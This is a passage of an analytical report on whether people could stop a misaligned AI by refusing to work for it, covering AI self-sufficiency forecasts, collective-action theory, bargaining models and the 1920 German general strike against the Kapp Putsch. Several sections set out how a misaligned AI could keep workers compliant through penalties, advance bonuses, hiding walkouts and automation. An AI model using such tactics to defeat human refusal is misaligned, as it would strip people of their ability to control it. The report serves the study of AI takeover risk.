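# Collective action barriers to humans withholding labor from a misaligned AI

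## What a misaligned AI would need people for

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. Researchers who work on this risk worry that a capable enough system could try to take power from people or kill them. A common reply is that the AI would need people to keep it running. AI systems need chips and electricity, and people build, supply and repair the equipment that provides them, so an AI that attacked these workers would cut off its own supply. If that is right, people could block a takeover until late in the process by refusing to work.

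An AI's dependence on people is different from their leverage over it. The AI depends on people to the extent that its operation and growth would suffer if they stopped working for it. People have leverage if they can change its conduct by withholding something it needs or harming its interests. For example, a city depends completely on its water engineers, but one engineer who quits on Monday and is replaced on Tuesday has no leverage over the city.

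A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, argues that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI. People run the power plants on the outside grid that supplies its electricity, and they make the replacements for parts that break. The graphics processors (GPUs) that do the computing last about five to seven years. The supply chain for new ones is among the most complicated in history, with steps in different parts of the world and only a few key companies at each step. Much of the know-how is local and exists mainly in employees' heads.

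How quickly a strike affected the AI would depend on which of these needs it left unmet. If grid operators walked out, data centres would lose power once the grid failed and their backup power ran out. If every chip engineer walked out, the AI's growth would stall, but its existing chips would keep working for years.

### The work that stands in the way

A misaligned AI's dependence on people would end once there was a self-sufficient AI population, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) defines in *Self-sufficient AI* as AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. The definition covers the chips, power supply and robots as well as the software. Her test is whether the AIs could keep making copies of themselves if every human suddenly died.

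Cotra starts with the work needed to keep the AIs running. Machines and buildings wear out, so robots would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power infrastructure and data centres. To grow, the AIs could at first fit more copies onto the same hardware by making their code more efficient, but those gains would run out. Further growth would require mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which print circuit patterns with light), and constructing buildings and new power sources for the chips. Over longer periods, the AIs would need substitutes for scarce materials and ways to survive pollution, heat and geomagnetic storms.

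An AI would not pass the test just by being able to do people's work. It might be able to run power plants through robots, but if people still ran the plants and then vanished, it might struggle to build the robots in time. Cotra considers this a merit of the definition because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate themselves about as fast as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. If she is wrong, people have more control over how long AI depends on them than its capabilities alone would suggest.

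Killing everyone would be self-defeating for an AI that was not yet self-sufficient, but it could do a great deal short of that. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. She also thinks they could plausibly become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* argues that a superintelligence would have little reason to get rid of people, since hordes of them already spend their days building server farms, chip capacity and power supplies. Dependence gives an AI a reason to keep its workers alive and working, but it gives the AI a reason to do what they want only if they can credibly threaten to stop working.

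### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Asterisk, 2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how long people will have labor that AI needs. Cotra, who works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance below 10% for the next 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

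Lee's case starts from how slowly delivery robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he reported on Starship's robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though as far as he can tell the hardware needed no breakthrough. Humanoid robots face worse problems. Current robot hands come nowhere near the human hand's many touch sensors and very fine control. A human body can also work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying. Even with a good prototype, Lee would expect factories to take another 10 to 20 years to build the hundred million or billion cheap, repairable robots needed to replace people.

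Cotra responds that today's humanoids are useless, she leans towards thinking, because they have bad brains rather than bad bodies. Manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, so if AI learned to operate them well, the remaining constraint would be how fast production could grow. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, is more bullish still. He argues that robots will proliferate once AI can do the cognitive work that people do, and that standard data on US industry imply a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. But that figure describes growth after full automation, and Lee's doubts are mostly about reaching full automation.

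They also disagree about tacit knowledge, which skilled workers have but cannot easily write down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on that knowledge, since automating the work would be profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Clara Collier, who moderated, objects that there is much less reason to automate the work of many obscure suppliers further up the chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover those jobs, much as general-purpose language models learned coding, conversation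 and essay writing at around the same time.

She also doesn't rule out that very capable AI could skip humanoid robots and design tiny, semi-biological machines that copy themselves. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, from Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, disputes a book's similar claim that any intelligence with a deep enough grasp of biochemistry could build its own self-replicating factories, arguing that it is probably not that simple.

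Much of the disagreement depends on how much very capable AI would speed up engineering in the physical world. Lee's examples are good evidence about how technology spreads when the pace depends on human engineers and ordinary profit margins, but weaker evidence about a world where far more capable AI does the engineering. Cotra's forecast assumes big gains in general intelligence. Nobody has observed such a world, so a 40-year gap between two informed people's estimates is about what one should expect.

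### Thousands of people, or tens of millions

The number of workers the AI still needs matters more for a strike than the date. Cotra suggested that a population of AIs might one day get by with millions of robots and only thousands of people, who would do the odd jobs that automation had missed. Lee thought tens of millions of people more likely. Robots may do 99% of a task and still need a person on site for the rest, and the sites are scattered. A mine in Chile needs someone at that mine, and other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect fibre. If a thousand people really were enough, he pointed out, the AI could instead use shoddy robots that broke every week and keep repairing them.

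When pressed for an exact number, Lee said he did not know whether it was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, and Lee did not object. She would like someone to map the whole production chain, count the people in it and track the count as it shrinks, because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a few willing defectors or coerced workers could supply everything the AI lacks.

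Tens of millions of workers in dozens of countries are hard to coerce but also hard to organise. A few hundred technicians could stop far more than their number suggests if they worked at a chokepoint, supplying an input that the AI needs and cannot get from anyone else.

Cotra and Lee describe a stage between today's economy and full AI self-sufficiency in which people do physical work using the AI's knowledge. Workers wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can at a reasonable cost. He does not think people would put up with an AI that ran society this way, and he hopes they wouldn't.

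Each worker has less leverage if an AI can direct people through earpieces. A Taiwanese technician who alone knows the right settings is hard to replace, but if the AI knows the settings and talks a worker through each step, almost anyone who can work with their hands could do the job. The AI could therefore need just as many people as before while depending much less on each of them. Companies also have an ordinary commercial reason to work this way. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on how AI might transform physical production, describes AI-directed human labour as the opening stage and estimates that it could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. People might start wearing the earpieces for good wages, at a respectable company, well before anyone had reason to think the AI was misaligned.

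### Rulers and the ruled

The idea that workers could stop an AI by refusing to work is a version of an older claim about governments. Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French magistrate, argued in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that a tyrant has only the power his subjects give him, and that they can defeat him without fighting if they stop supporting him. The American political scientist Gene Sharp based a theory of nonviolent resistance on the same idea in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that rulers need people's labour, skills, obedience and material resources, and cannot rule if enough people withdraw them. Scholars often call this the consent theory of power.

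*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to explain why economies and states serve human interests as well as they do. People steer these systems openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying to, because the systems cannot function without human labour and thought. States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, who can question or refuse an order. The paper's best evidence is the "rentier state", which gets most of its income from oil or similar sources, depends less on its citizens and can be less responsive to them. The paper argues that if AI did the work, unions would lose leverage and governments would have less need for anyone's goodwill.

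In this scenario, companies and governments adopt AI because it is useful, and people gradually lose influence as a side effect, even if no AI schemes against them. The argument about strikes usually depends on workers still being indispensable when the AI turns out to be misaligned, but ordinary business decisions could have removed much of their leverage by then.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a person who seizes power. Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, which spreads power through society. Advanced AI could replace all these people with systems loyal to one leader, and strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve nothing. On the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that eventually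 handed back power because so much of society was dissatisfied and the country could not function well without their cooperation. A regime with capable enough AI might not have had to give up power. As with a human ruler, as long as an AI that ruled in its own right needed people to cooperate, they could constrain it.

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, doubts that leverage explains so much. In *AI & Jobs*, he uses "thin veneer" for the view that rights and welfare rest on the threat of strikes and revolt, and contrasts it with a "deep utopia" in which people share generously once there is plenty to share. His own view, the "thick veneer", lies between the two: laws, habits and shared norms would keep institutions working for some time after people lost their economic leverage. The norms would then decay, because they grew out of a life in which most people worked and faced similar risks,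 and nobody would have the leverage to restore them.

Leicht is writing about people who are under the power of other people, and his reassurance applies poorly to a misaligned AI. The owners of an automated economy might still feel some obligation to their fellow citizens, but an AI with goals that no one intended may feel none. His point does hold for the people around the AI. Unions, courts and the habit of not crossing a picket line could all outlast the conditions that produced them, and all of them would help workers who wanted to refuse together.

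### A group that has to act as one

The consent theory describes what would happen if people withdrew their cooperation, but not how they would coordinate to do so. In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Borretti argues that a group has a say in how it is ruled only if it can coordinate and either has the means of violence or does work that others cannot do without. Medieval peasants grew all the food, but they could not exploit others' dependence on them because they were poor, illiterate and dispersed. The Soviet Union had an educated workforce and modern telephones, but in Borretti's view the state neutralised both by watching and censoring every channel through which people might have organised.

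In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes something similar among soldiers. He explains how a plotter with a tenth of the army can beat an incumbent whom most of the other soldiers still prefer, even though that majority is strong enough to stop the coup. The plotter seizes prominent buildings and the radio station and announces that the military is behind the coup. Each loyal soldier hears no one object, concludes that the others have switched sides, and keeps quiet too.

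An AI that needs ten million workers depends on them as a group, but each worker decides alone whether to turn up. One person's absence would barely affect the AI, and that person could lose a month's wages or worse. So even workers who all want the AI stopped may each wait for the others, either to avoid that loss or because they doubt that enough people will join.

How bad this problem gets depends on how much the AI needs people and what it controls. A strike can't affect an AI that needs nobody, and people can probably shut down an AI that needs them for everything and has no hold over them. From here on, this report assumes a case between the two, in which the AI still needs people to run its power plants, mines, chip factories and repairs, but already controls some of their communications, their pay or the information that reaches them.

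## Why people who all want to stop may keep working

In a free-rider problem, workers want the AI stopped but leave the striking to others, because each of them gains from a successful strike whether or not she takes part. In an assurance problem, workers are willing to strike with the others but doubt that enough of them will join. An outsider would see people still working at the power plant in both cases, but the two problems need different remedies.

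### Leaving it to the others

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson concluded that rational, self-interested people in a large group will hold back from acting on a common interest, even if they agree unanimously about what they want and how to get it. One person's contribution makes no noticeable difference to the result, and that person benefits from the result whether or not they contribute. Olson was disputing an assumption he found across the social sciences, that groups act on common interests much as individuals act on personal ones.

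Workers have an especially strong temptation not to join a strike. When some workers walk out, labour becomes scarcer, so those who keep working earn at least as much as before, while the strikers earn nothing. If the strike wins, everybody gets the raise. Olson thought American strikes had so often turned violent because the strikers' colleagues had every economic reason to keep working, which led strikers to use force. The unions were mostly moderate, and their aims should have offended conservatives less than those of socialists or anarchists, yet their disputes seem to have caused much more violence.

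Olson's remedy is a selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether a person takes part. Britain's Amalgamated Society of Engineers, founded in 1851, offered its members unemployment, sickness and retirement benefits. American railway unions provided insurance when many insurance companies would not cover the work because it was so dangerous. But Olson found only a few large unions that depended mainly on such benefits. Most relied on compulsion, and in his day about 95% of unionised American workers were covered by arrangements that made membership very hard to avoid.

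Olson thought collective action could succeed if organisers found a way to give people an incentive to join, according to Econlib's biography of him. He made an exception for small groups, in which one member may gain enough to take on the whole effort alone, or people at least notice who isn't helping. He thought unions had to begin in small workplaces, because unorganised workers don't yet have an organisation that can compel anyone. People who wanted to stop working for an AI might also have to start in small workplaces, without a strike fund or a membership rule. An AI that ran the payroll would already have a selective incentive, because it could pay only those who kept working.

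### Waiting for the others

In *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action*, the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn (1996) sets out how the assurance problem differs from the free-rider problem in only one respect. A worker can strike with the others, work while they strike, work while everyone else works, or strike alone. In both problems, striking alone is the worst outcome for her and everyone working is the second worst. In the free-rider problem, which game theorists model as a prisoner's dilemma, her first choice is to work while the others strike, and her second is to strike with them. The assurance problem reverses these two preferences, so a worker who is sure the others will strike will join them.

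Heckathorn argues that the appeal of not joining depends on how results grow with participation. If a partial strike achieves little and a full one achieves a great deal, not joining becomes less attractive. FAO's *Co-ordinated contributions* gives the example of fishing communities that guard their coastal waters against mechanised boats, where the effort has to reach a critical size before it does any good. Electricity grids are probably similar, since overtime can cover the loss of a tenth of the operators but not the loss of nearly all of them.

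Even when everyone in a group wants to stop working, doubt that others will join in can be enough to keep them at work. Heckathorn cites the social psychologist Bert Klandermans, who found that when most union members believe few will take part, the belief becomes self-fulfilling and participation spirals downward.

The political scientist Michael Chwe (2001) points out in *Rational Ritual* that solving a free-rider problem means changing people's motives, for instance with legal penalties, whereas people in an assurance problem already want to act together. *Institutions and the Free Rider* argues that the prisoner's dilemma helps explain why institutions break down but not why anyone builds them, while people who need assurance have a reason to set up institutions that coordinate them. In practice the two problems overlap, because punishing strikebreakers also takes a group, and Chwe notes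 that most people will help punish only if others do.

Workers may free-ride even when survival is at stake, because a worker who stays at her desk while others stop the AI survives just as surely as they do. A bigger stake doesn't change this much. Suppose she would pay $10 million to stay alive, and the chance that her own absence decides the outcome is one in ten million. The improvement in her chance of survival from striking is then worth one dollar to her, while striking costs her a month's wages. Striking is worth more to her if she also cares about everyone else's survival. Olson thought altruism rarely mattered in practice, but he was writing about economic organisations, and he said his theory was not much use for studying religious or charitable ones.

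The stronger reason to expect an assurance problem is that people who kept working would gain little from it if the refusal succeeded. After a wage strike, the employer still pays the workers who stayed loyal and may hold a grudge against those who didn't. If people stop an AI, its wages and punishments stop too. Anyone who had kept it running would also have to live among neighbours it had threatened to kill. And a refusal would probably have to be nearly complete to work at all, which is Heckathorn's condition. So the assurance problem fits a refusal aimed at survival better than the free-rider problem does, at least among workers already convinced of the danger. Free riding would return if workers thought more than enough others had already walked out.

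### How sure a worker has to be

Suppose staying at work is worth 0 to a worker. If she joins a refusal and enough others join too, she gets +5. If too few join, she gets −10, because she loses her job or worse. The +5 is how much better off she is for joining a successful refusal than for sitting it out. It doesn't include survival, because she survives a successful refusal whether or not she joins.

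Let *p* be her estimate of the chance that enough others will join. Joining is then worth 5*p* − 10(1 − *p*) to her, which is positive only if *p* is above 2/3. If the opponent doubles the penalty to 20, she needs *p* above 4/5. Heavier penalties move this threshold closer to 1, but it never reaches 1. A worker who is certain of success will join however harsh the penalty is, because in this example the penalty falls only on people whose refusal fails.

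If the penalty is 10 again but she also gets a bonus of 5 for staying, joining has to be worth more than 5. That requires 15*p* to be more than 15, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. Even if success were certain, she would be indifferent between joining and staying. A modest bonus can therefore remove her reason to join at every probability of success, which no penalty in this example can do.

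However, she must be able to keep the bonus if the AI falls. If the AI only promises to pay her next year, a successful refusal makes the promise worthless, so she expects the bonus only if the refusal fails. She then joins if *p* is above 3/4.

| What the opponent does | Confidence she needs before joining |
|---|---|
| Penalty of 10 | more than 2/3 |
| Penalty of 20 | more than 4/5 |
| Penalty of 10, bonus of 5 paid in advance | no confidence is enough |
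| Penalty of 10, bonus of 5 promised for later | more than 3/4 |

Suppose every worker faces the penalty of 10. They all join if each is 90% sure of the others, and they all stay at work if each is only 50% sure. Either way, their confidence or doubt turns out to be justified. *Elevating Common Knowledge* (Chwe, 2015) describes the same pattern among millions of people who would each march if a million others did. They may all end up marching or all end up at home, even though their wishes are the same in both cases.

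### One missing person

Workers differ in how much they have to lose. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gives each person a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who must join before that person does. He applies this model to strikes, among other cases, and expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it, because being one of only a few strikers is more dangerous for them.

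His main example is a crowd on the verge of a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to 100 workers at a plant. One worker has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The worker with threshold 0 walks out, which is enough for the worker with threshold 1 to follow. Those two are enough for the worker with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are outside. If the worker with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first worker would still walk out, but nobody would follow just one person, and the other 99 would keep working.

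An observer would conclude that the first plant was full of militants and the second had one malcontent, even though the plants differ in only one worker's threshold. Granovetter's point is that you can't infer what people want from what the group does, so a quiet plant may be full of people who are nearly ready to leave.

He also tried a more ordinary distribution of thresholds, a bell curve with an average of 25. Only a few people join when the thresholds are close together, and the number rises to about six as the spread widens. At a standard deviation of about 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100. The average threshold stays the same throughout, so a survey that reported only the average would not reveal the jump.

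Chance also affects whether a group acts. Suppose a whole city has the even spread of thresholds from 0 to 99%, and groups of 100 form at random. Granovetter calculates that 37% of the groups will contain nobody willing to go first, and another 14% will have one such person but nobody ready to go second. In about half the groups, at most one person acts. If the groups were the crews of different power plants, some plants would empty and others would run normally, even though their workers felt the same about the AI.

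Friendship can raise or lower the number of people who join. Granovetter imagines someone with a threshold of 50% who sees that 48 of 100 people have joined. If she counts each friend twice, and 15 of her 20 friends have joined, she sees 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins too. But when he and his colleagues simulated friendships in the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the long chain of people joining one after another usually broke, and the most common result was a single participant.

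Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that when people behave a little unpredictably, the outcome is less sensitive to small changes in who belongs to the group. Someone who walks out on impulse can fill the gap left by a missing person, so one accidental gap should worry organisers less than Granovetter's example suggests. But an opponent could create gaps on purpose. In the original plant, nobody would be willing to start if every threshold rose by one, or if the only person willing to go first were transferred out. Hidden readiness to act can also surprise rulers, and Timur Kuran and Susanne Lohmann used related ideas to explain the sudden uprisings of 1989.

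In the simplest version of Granovetter's model, everyone can see how many others have joined. Workers at one plant gate can see this for themselves, but ten million workers in dozens of countries have to rely on reports of how many others have stopped working.

### Knowing what the others know

Suppose an organiser privately asks ten million workers whether they will strike on Monday, and all say yes. Each worker knows only her own answer. The organiser then writes to each one separately to say that everyone agreed. A worker who believes her letter still doesn't know whether the others got one or believed it. If she thinks they doubt that everyone agreed, she expects them to go to work, so she goes to work herself.

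The workers lack common knowledge that they all want to stop. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. To show why the further levels matter, Chwe uses the example of two colleagues at opposite ends of a crowded bus. A friend calls from the pavement and invites them both for a drink. Each wants to get off only if the other does. Even if both hear the call, one may stay on because he isn't sure that the other heard. He may still stay on if he sees her look up but can't tell whether she has seen him. Eye contact would remove the doubt by making it common knowledge that both had heard.

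Recipients of an email can see who else got it if the sender lists them openly, but not if the sender uses blind copies. Chwe argues that governments censor public meetings, flags and even graffiti so heavily because people who see them also learn that others have seen them.

Egypt's bread policy shows how a government can avoid mass protest. President Sadat's attempt to raise the price of a loaf in 1977 set off major riots. Afterwards the government gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Anyone could notice that their own loaf had shrunk, but they couldn't tell how many other people had noticed. An AI that cut its workers' pay or safety a little at a time, in different places, would leave them similarly unsure how many others had noticed.

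People can also be badly wrong about what others think. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while 72% believed that most white people in their area did. Workers who misjudged their colleagues by that much would stay at work even if nearly everyone in the plant wanted to leave.

Some experimental evidence suggests that hearing a message together matters. Chwe describes a study by Eric Arias in a rural community in Oaxaca, Mexico. People who listened at home to a radio-style soap opera against violence towards women did not significantly change their attitudes, but it did have an effect when villagers heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. The words were the same, but the public broadcasts let each listener know that others had heard them too. The study covered only one small community, and it measured attitudes rather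 than participation in something as demanding as a strike.

*Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) accepts that ordinary human coordination never reaches the ideal of an endless chain of "she knows that I know", and that people get by with rules of thumb. One is to gather the group and have each member declare, face to face and in public, that they are willing to take part. In the payoff example, a worker doesn't have to be certain that enough others will join, only more than two-thirds sure, and those others need similar confidence in one another. A mass meeting can give them that confidence, while ten million private conversations may not, even if all of them go well.

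Close-knit groups have an advantage in coordinating a stoppage. News travels slowly among people whose friends all know each other, but each of them has a better idea of what the others have heard. A repair crew that has worked together for years may therefore find it easier to stop work together than a much larger group of strangers on a messaging service.

### Being needed and being replaceable

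Even workers who trust each other completely need something to bargain with. Aydin Mohseni (2026), in the preprint *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, calculates how much bargaining strength people get from an AI's dependence on them. He defines the AI's independence, θ, as the fraction of its full productivity it would keep without human support. If θ is 0.3, the AI could produce 30% as much on its own, and its dependence, 1 − θ, is 0.7.

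An AI that cares nothing for people will give them resources only to protect its output, so the most it will give them is the fraction 1 − θ of its output that it would lose without them. That fraction stays the same as the AI becomes more capable, because its output with people and its output without them grow in proportion. People gain leverage if they can impose other losses on the AI, but those losses matter less as its output grows.

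People may get much less than 1 − θ, the share of its output the AI would lose without them. Mohseni computes one path along which the AI becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining. People need a third of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and the AI would lose more than a third of its output without them until θ reaches about 0.67. But people become worse off than before when θ is only about 0.34, because the AI's bargaining power has grown. At that point, the AI still needs them for about two-thirds of its output. Mohseni chose the path to illustrate the model, so the figures aren't forecasts.

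Most of these results treat humanity as a single bargainer, which assumes that people have already solved the problem of acting together. Proposition 8 does not make this assumption. It states that if the AI could buy an input from any of several identical groups of people, each group ends up with only what it would get without an agreement, however much the AI needs the input.

Suppose two maintenance crews can each do all the work the AI needs, and the AI gains 1,000 from that work. Each crew had 10 before AI and gets 4 if it has no deal with the AI. If one crew asks for 50, the other can win the contract by asking for 49, so the first has a reason to ask for 48. The bidding stops at 4, because neither crew would work for less than it gets without a deal. Both crews are then worse off than before AI. The result would be the same if the AI gained a million.

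Mohseni assumes that there are at least two such groups, that they set their demands separately, and that the AI deals with the group that demands least and doesn't care about any of them. He also assumes that a group without an agreement is worse off than it was before AI. If some groups would fare worse than others without an agreement, the group that wins the deal can still get no more than the second-worst-off group would have without one.

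The assumption most open to question is that one group can supply all the labor the AI needs. If the AI needs ten million technicians and only ten million exist, no other crew is free to replace one that asks for more. The result fits an AI that needs a thousand odd jobs done and can choose among millions of people much better than it fits one that needs tens of millions of workers at scattered sites. It would also fit better once earpieces had made crews interchangeable.

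The result doesn't apply to a coalition that jointly controls the input, because the proof relies on a rival outside the deal who can ask for less. If every crew that could do the work agrees on one set of terms, no such rival exists, and the coalition can bargain like a single supplier for anything up to the full value of its cooperation. But each crew would still gain by breaking away and asking for slightly less. Holding the coalition together is therefore another case of Olson's collective action problem, and Mohseni doesn't model how workers would solve it.

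People who already control a chokepoint have no rivals to undercut them. If there are few of them, they also have the advantages that Olson saw in small groups. Mohseni computes an example in which a small elite, 5% of the population, controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI cares nothing for people, the elite stays better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92. When θ is 0.5, everyone else stays better off than before AI only if the AI's alignment is at least 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and loses more if bargaining fails. When he gives them the same bargaining power and losses as the elite, they need no alignment at θ = 0.5.

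The example is therefore weak evidence about how large the gap would be. But it raises the possibility that the people best placed to stop the AI would also be the ones benefiting most from it. They might use their position to ask for more money rather than to strike.

### What an opponent can change

An employer, a government or an AI that wants people to keep working can change the penalty for refusing, the reward for staying, what workers believe about each other, and the supply of substitutes.

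Threats that work take few resources, because the AI never has to carry them out. But they get weaker as more people stop working. Granovetter notes that a rioter's chance of arrest falls as the crowd grows, and an AI that needs ten million workers can't sack them all. Penalties should therefore matter most early on, when they can deter the few people who are willing to stop before many others have.

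Rewards can keep people working even when they are sure a stoppage would succeed, but the AI has to pay everyone who stays, preferably in advance. This could be ruinously expensive with ten million workers, though it would cost very little with a few hundred technicians at a chokepoint.

The opponent can keep workers from striking without changing their payoffs, by changing what they believe about each other. A worker who needs to be two-thirds sure that the others will strike will join if she is 80% sure and stay at work if she is 60% sure. The opponent can lower her confidence by hiding walkouts that have happened or reporting that everyone else has gone back to work, even if she still thinks the AI is harmful and striking is right. The economist Chris Edmond has modelled a regime that manipulates information in this way to keep citizens from coordinating against it.

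Substitute workers raise the number of people who have to refuse. If a plant with 100 workers needs 60 to run, 41 of them can stop it by leaving. If the opponent can bring in 20 outsiders, 61 have to leave. A worker who learns about the outsiders has reason to expect failure even if none of her colleagues has changed their mind. The outsiders also give the opponent another source of labor, which weakens any coalition inside the plant. Automation has both effects too, and its effect outlasts the dispute because it raises the threshold θ.

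## The German general strike of 1920

In March 1920 rebel troops drove Germany's elected government out of Berlin and installed their own, which gave up within five days. A general strike was one of the main reasons it failed. Workers in different cities, trades and parties stopped work at almost the same time, although the rebels threatened to shoot pickets and sometimes did.

### Five days in March

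The Treaty of Versailles obliged Germany to shrink its army, so the government ordered the Freikorps, volunteer units made up largely of former soldiers, to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, demanded that the government withdraw the order. He was plotting with Wolfgang Kapp, an East Prussian official, and on the night of 12 March he sent the Ehrhardt Brigade, a Freikorps unit of 5,000 men, towards Berlin.

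The defence minister, Gustav Noske, wanted to fight. Arnold Brecht, a senior official at the Chancellery, recalled that all but one of the assembled generals advised against it, saying that German troops did not shoot at each other (*Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920*, 1966). The cabinet left for Dresden to avoid capture, then went on to Stuttgart when the commander in Dresden would not fully commit himself. On the morning of Saturday 13 March, the brigade occupied the government quarter and Kapp declared himself chancellor.

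As the ministers were leaving, their press chief handed Brecht a written call for a general strike to pass to the newspapers. The press chief had handwritten the names of the Social Democratic ministers at the bottom, and the ministers later tried to deny that they had issued the call. According to the historian Schneider's *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920* (2021), the main federation of manual workers' unions, the ADGB, and its white-collar counterpart backed the call that afternoon. The International Institute of Social History's *General Strike in Berlin* gives the opposite order, in which the unions called the strike and the government supported it after some doubt. Brecht's version is more believable because he had the document before the rebels arrived, but his account doesn't prove that the ministers had approved the text.

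The strike took hold in Berlin on Sunday and in the rest of the country on Monday. Schneider puts the number of strikers at 12 million, which some accounts give as an upper limit. Trains, trams and buses stopped, and factories and public offices closed. Nobody delivered the post, connected telephone calls or printed newspapers. Berlin also lost electricity, gas and water, according to GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents. The artist Käthe Kollwitz, who lived in a working-class part of the city, wrote in her diary about the rumours and the interruptions to food, water and power.

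Senior officials also refused to work for Kapp. A man came into Brecht's room with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked whether he would serve the new chancellor. Brecht replied that he knew only the constitutional one, put on his coat and left. He had the Chancellery's metal stamps in his coat pockets, and had taken them because he remembered how bare a decree looked without one. Most of the state secretaries, the officials who ran the ministries, stayed loyal to the old government. The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, refused to pay out the rebel soldiers' wages. Officials went over to Kapp in significant numbers only in the eastern provinces.

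Kapp first offered Carl Legien, the head of the ADGB, union seats in his government if the strike ended. When Legien turned him down, Kapp decreed that strike leaders and pickets could face summary execution, and in several places Freikorps soldiers fired on marches and groups of strikers. The strike continued, and on 17 March Kapp and Lüttwitz gave up. The next day bystanders booed the brigade as it marched out of Berlin, and the soldiers fired machine guns at the crowd, killing 12 people.

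### How millions of people stopped together

At half past six on the Saturday morning, Brecht rang his brother, told him that a coup was about to happen and that a strike call had gone out, and asked for his advice. His brother had none, but said he was going to fill his bathtub, because he had learned from earlier strikes that the water supply would probably fail. Nobody had stopped work yet, and most people in Berlin hadn't heard about the coup, but he took it for granted that a great many of them would strike. Strikes had been an everyday event since the revolution of November 1918, so workers had good reason to expect the same, and those who did already had most of the assurance they needed to join.

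The unions also had branches and officials in place before the coup, so nobody had to build an organisation over a weekend. In *When Workers’ Councils Defeated the Far-Right Coup in Germany* (Weipert and Balhorn, 2020), the historian Axel Weipert gives more credit to the workers' councils, a form of grassroots democracy that the revolution had made common. In this account, the councils organised the resistance. The two accounts are compatible, because a national federation can tell a railwayman in Hamburg that railwaymen in Munich are stopping, but his workmates are better placed to tell him whether his own depot will.

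The government's call gave everyone the same instruction at the same time, and each person could assume that others had received it. It also meant that an official who stayed away from work was obeying the lawful government, which probably mattered to people who would never have joined an ordinary strike. The call could have these effects whether or not the ministers had really signed it, as long as workers believed it was genuine and believed that their colleagues did too.

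Soldiers occupied the ministries one morning and Kapp, whom nobody had elected, called himself chancellor, so people who disagreed about almost everything else could see that this was a coup. When loaves shrank in Egypt, by contrast, each customer was unsure what other customers had noticed. Supporters of the Communists and the Independent Social Democrats, the two parties to the left of the governing Social Democrats, often hated the government they were rescuing. Schneider thinks most of them still wanted to stop Kapp, and that many also hoped the strike would win changes the revolution had failed to bring, such as public ownership of key industries.

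Some leaders took longer to decide than their members, who in many cases were already on strike. The Communist Party rejected the strike on the first day and supported it on the second. The Christian unions joined on 15 March and the civil servants' federation on 16 March. This pattern resembles Granovetter's chain of thresholds, in which each group that walks out makes it safer for the next. It also suggests that formal decisions were only part of why people went on strike.

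The strikers also had to hold out for only a few days. Losing a few days' wages is a hardship, but most households can survive it without a strike fund. Kapp's threats were frightening, but he could not post soldiers at every depot and factory in the country. He also had no easy way to tell workers that everyone else was going back, because he had banned Berlin's newspapers until Monday while he formed a cabinet, and by Monday the printers were on strike. A longer strike would have been much harder on the strikers, who were going without water and electricity themselves.

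### Strikers, officials and hesitant officers

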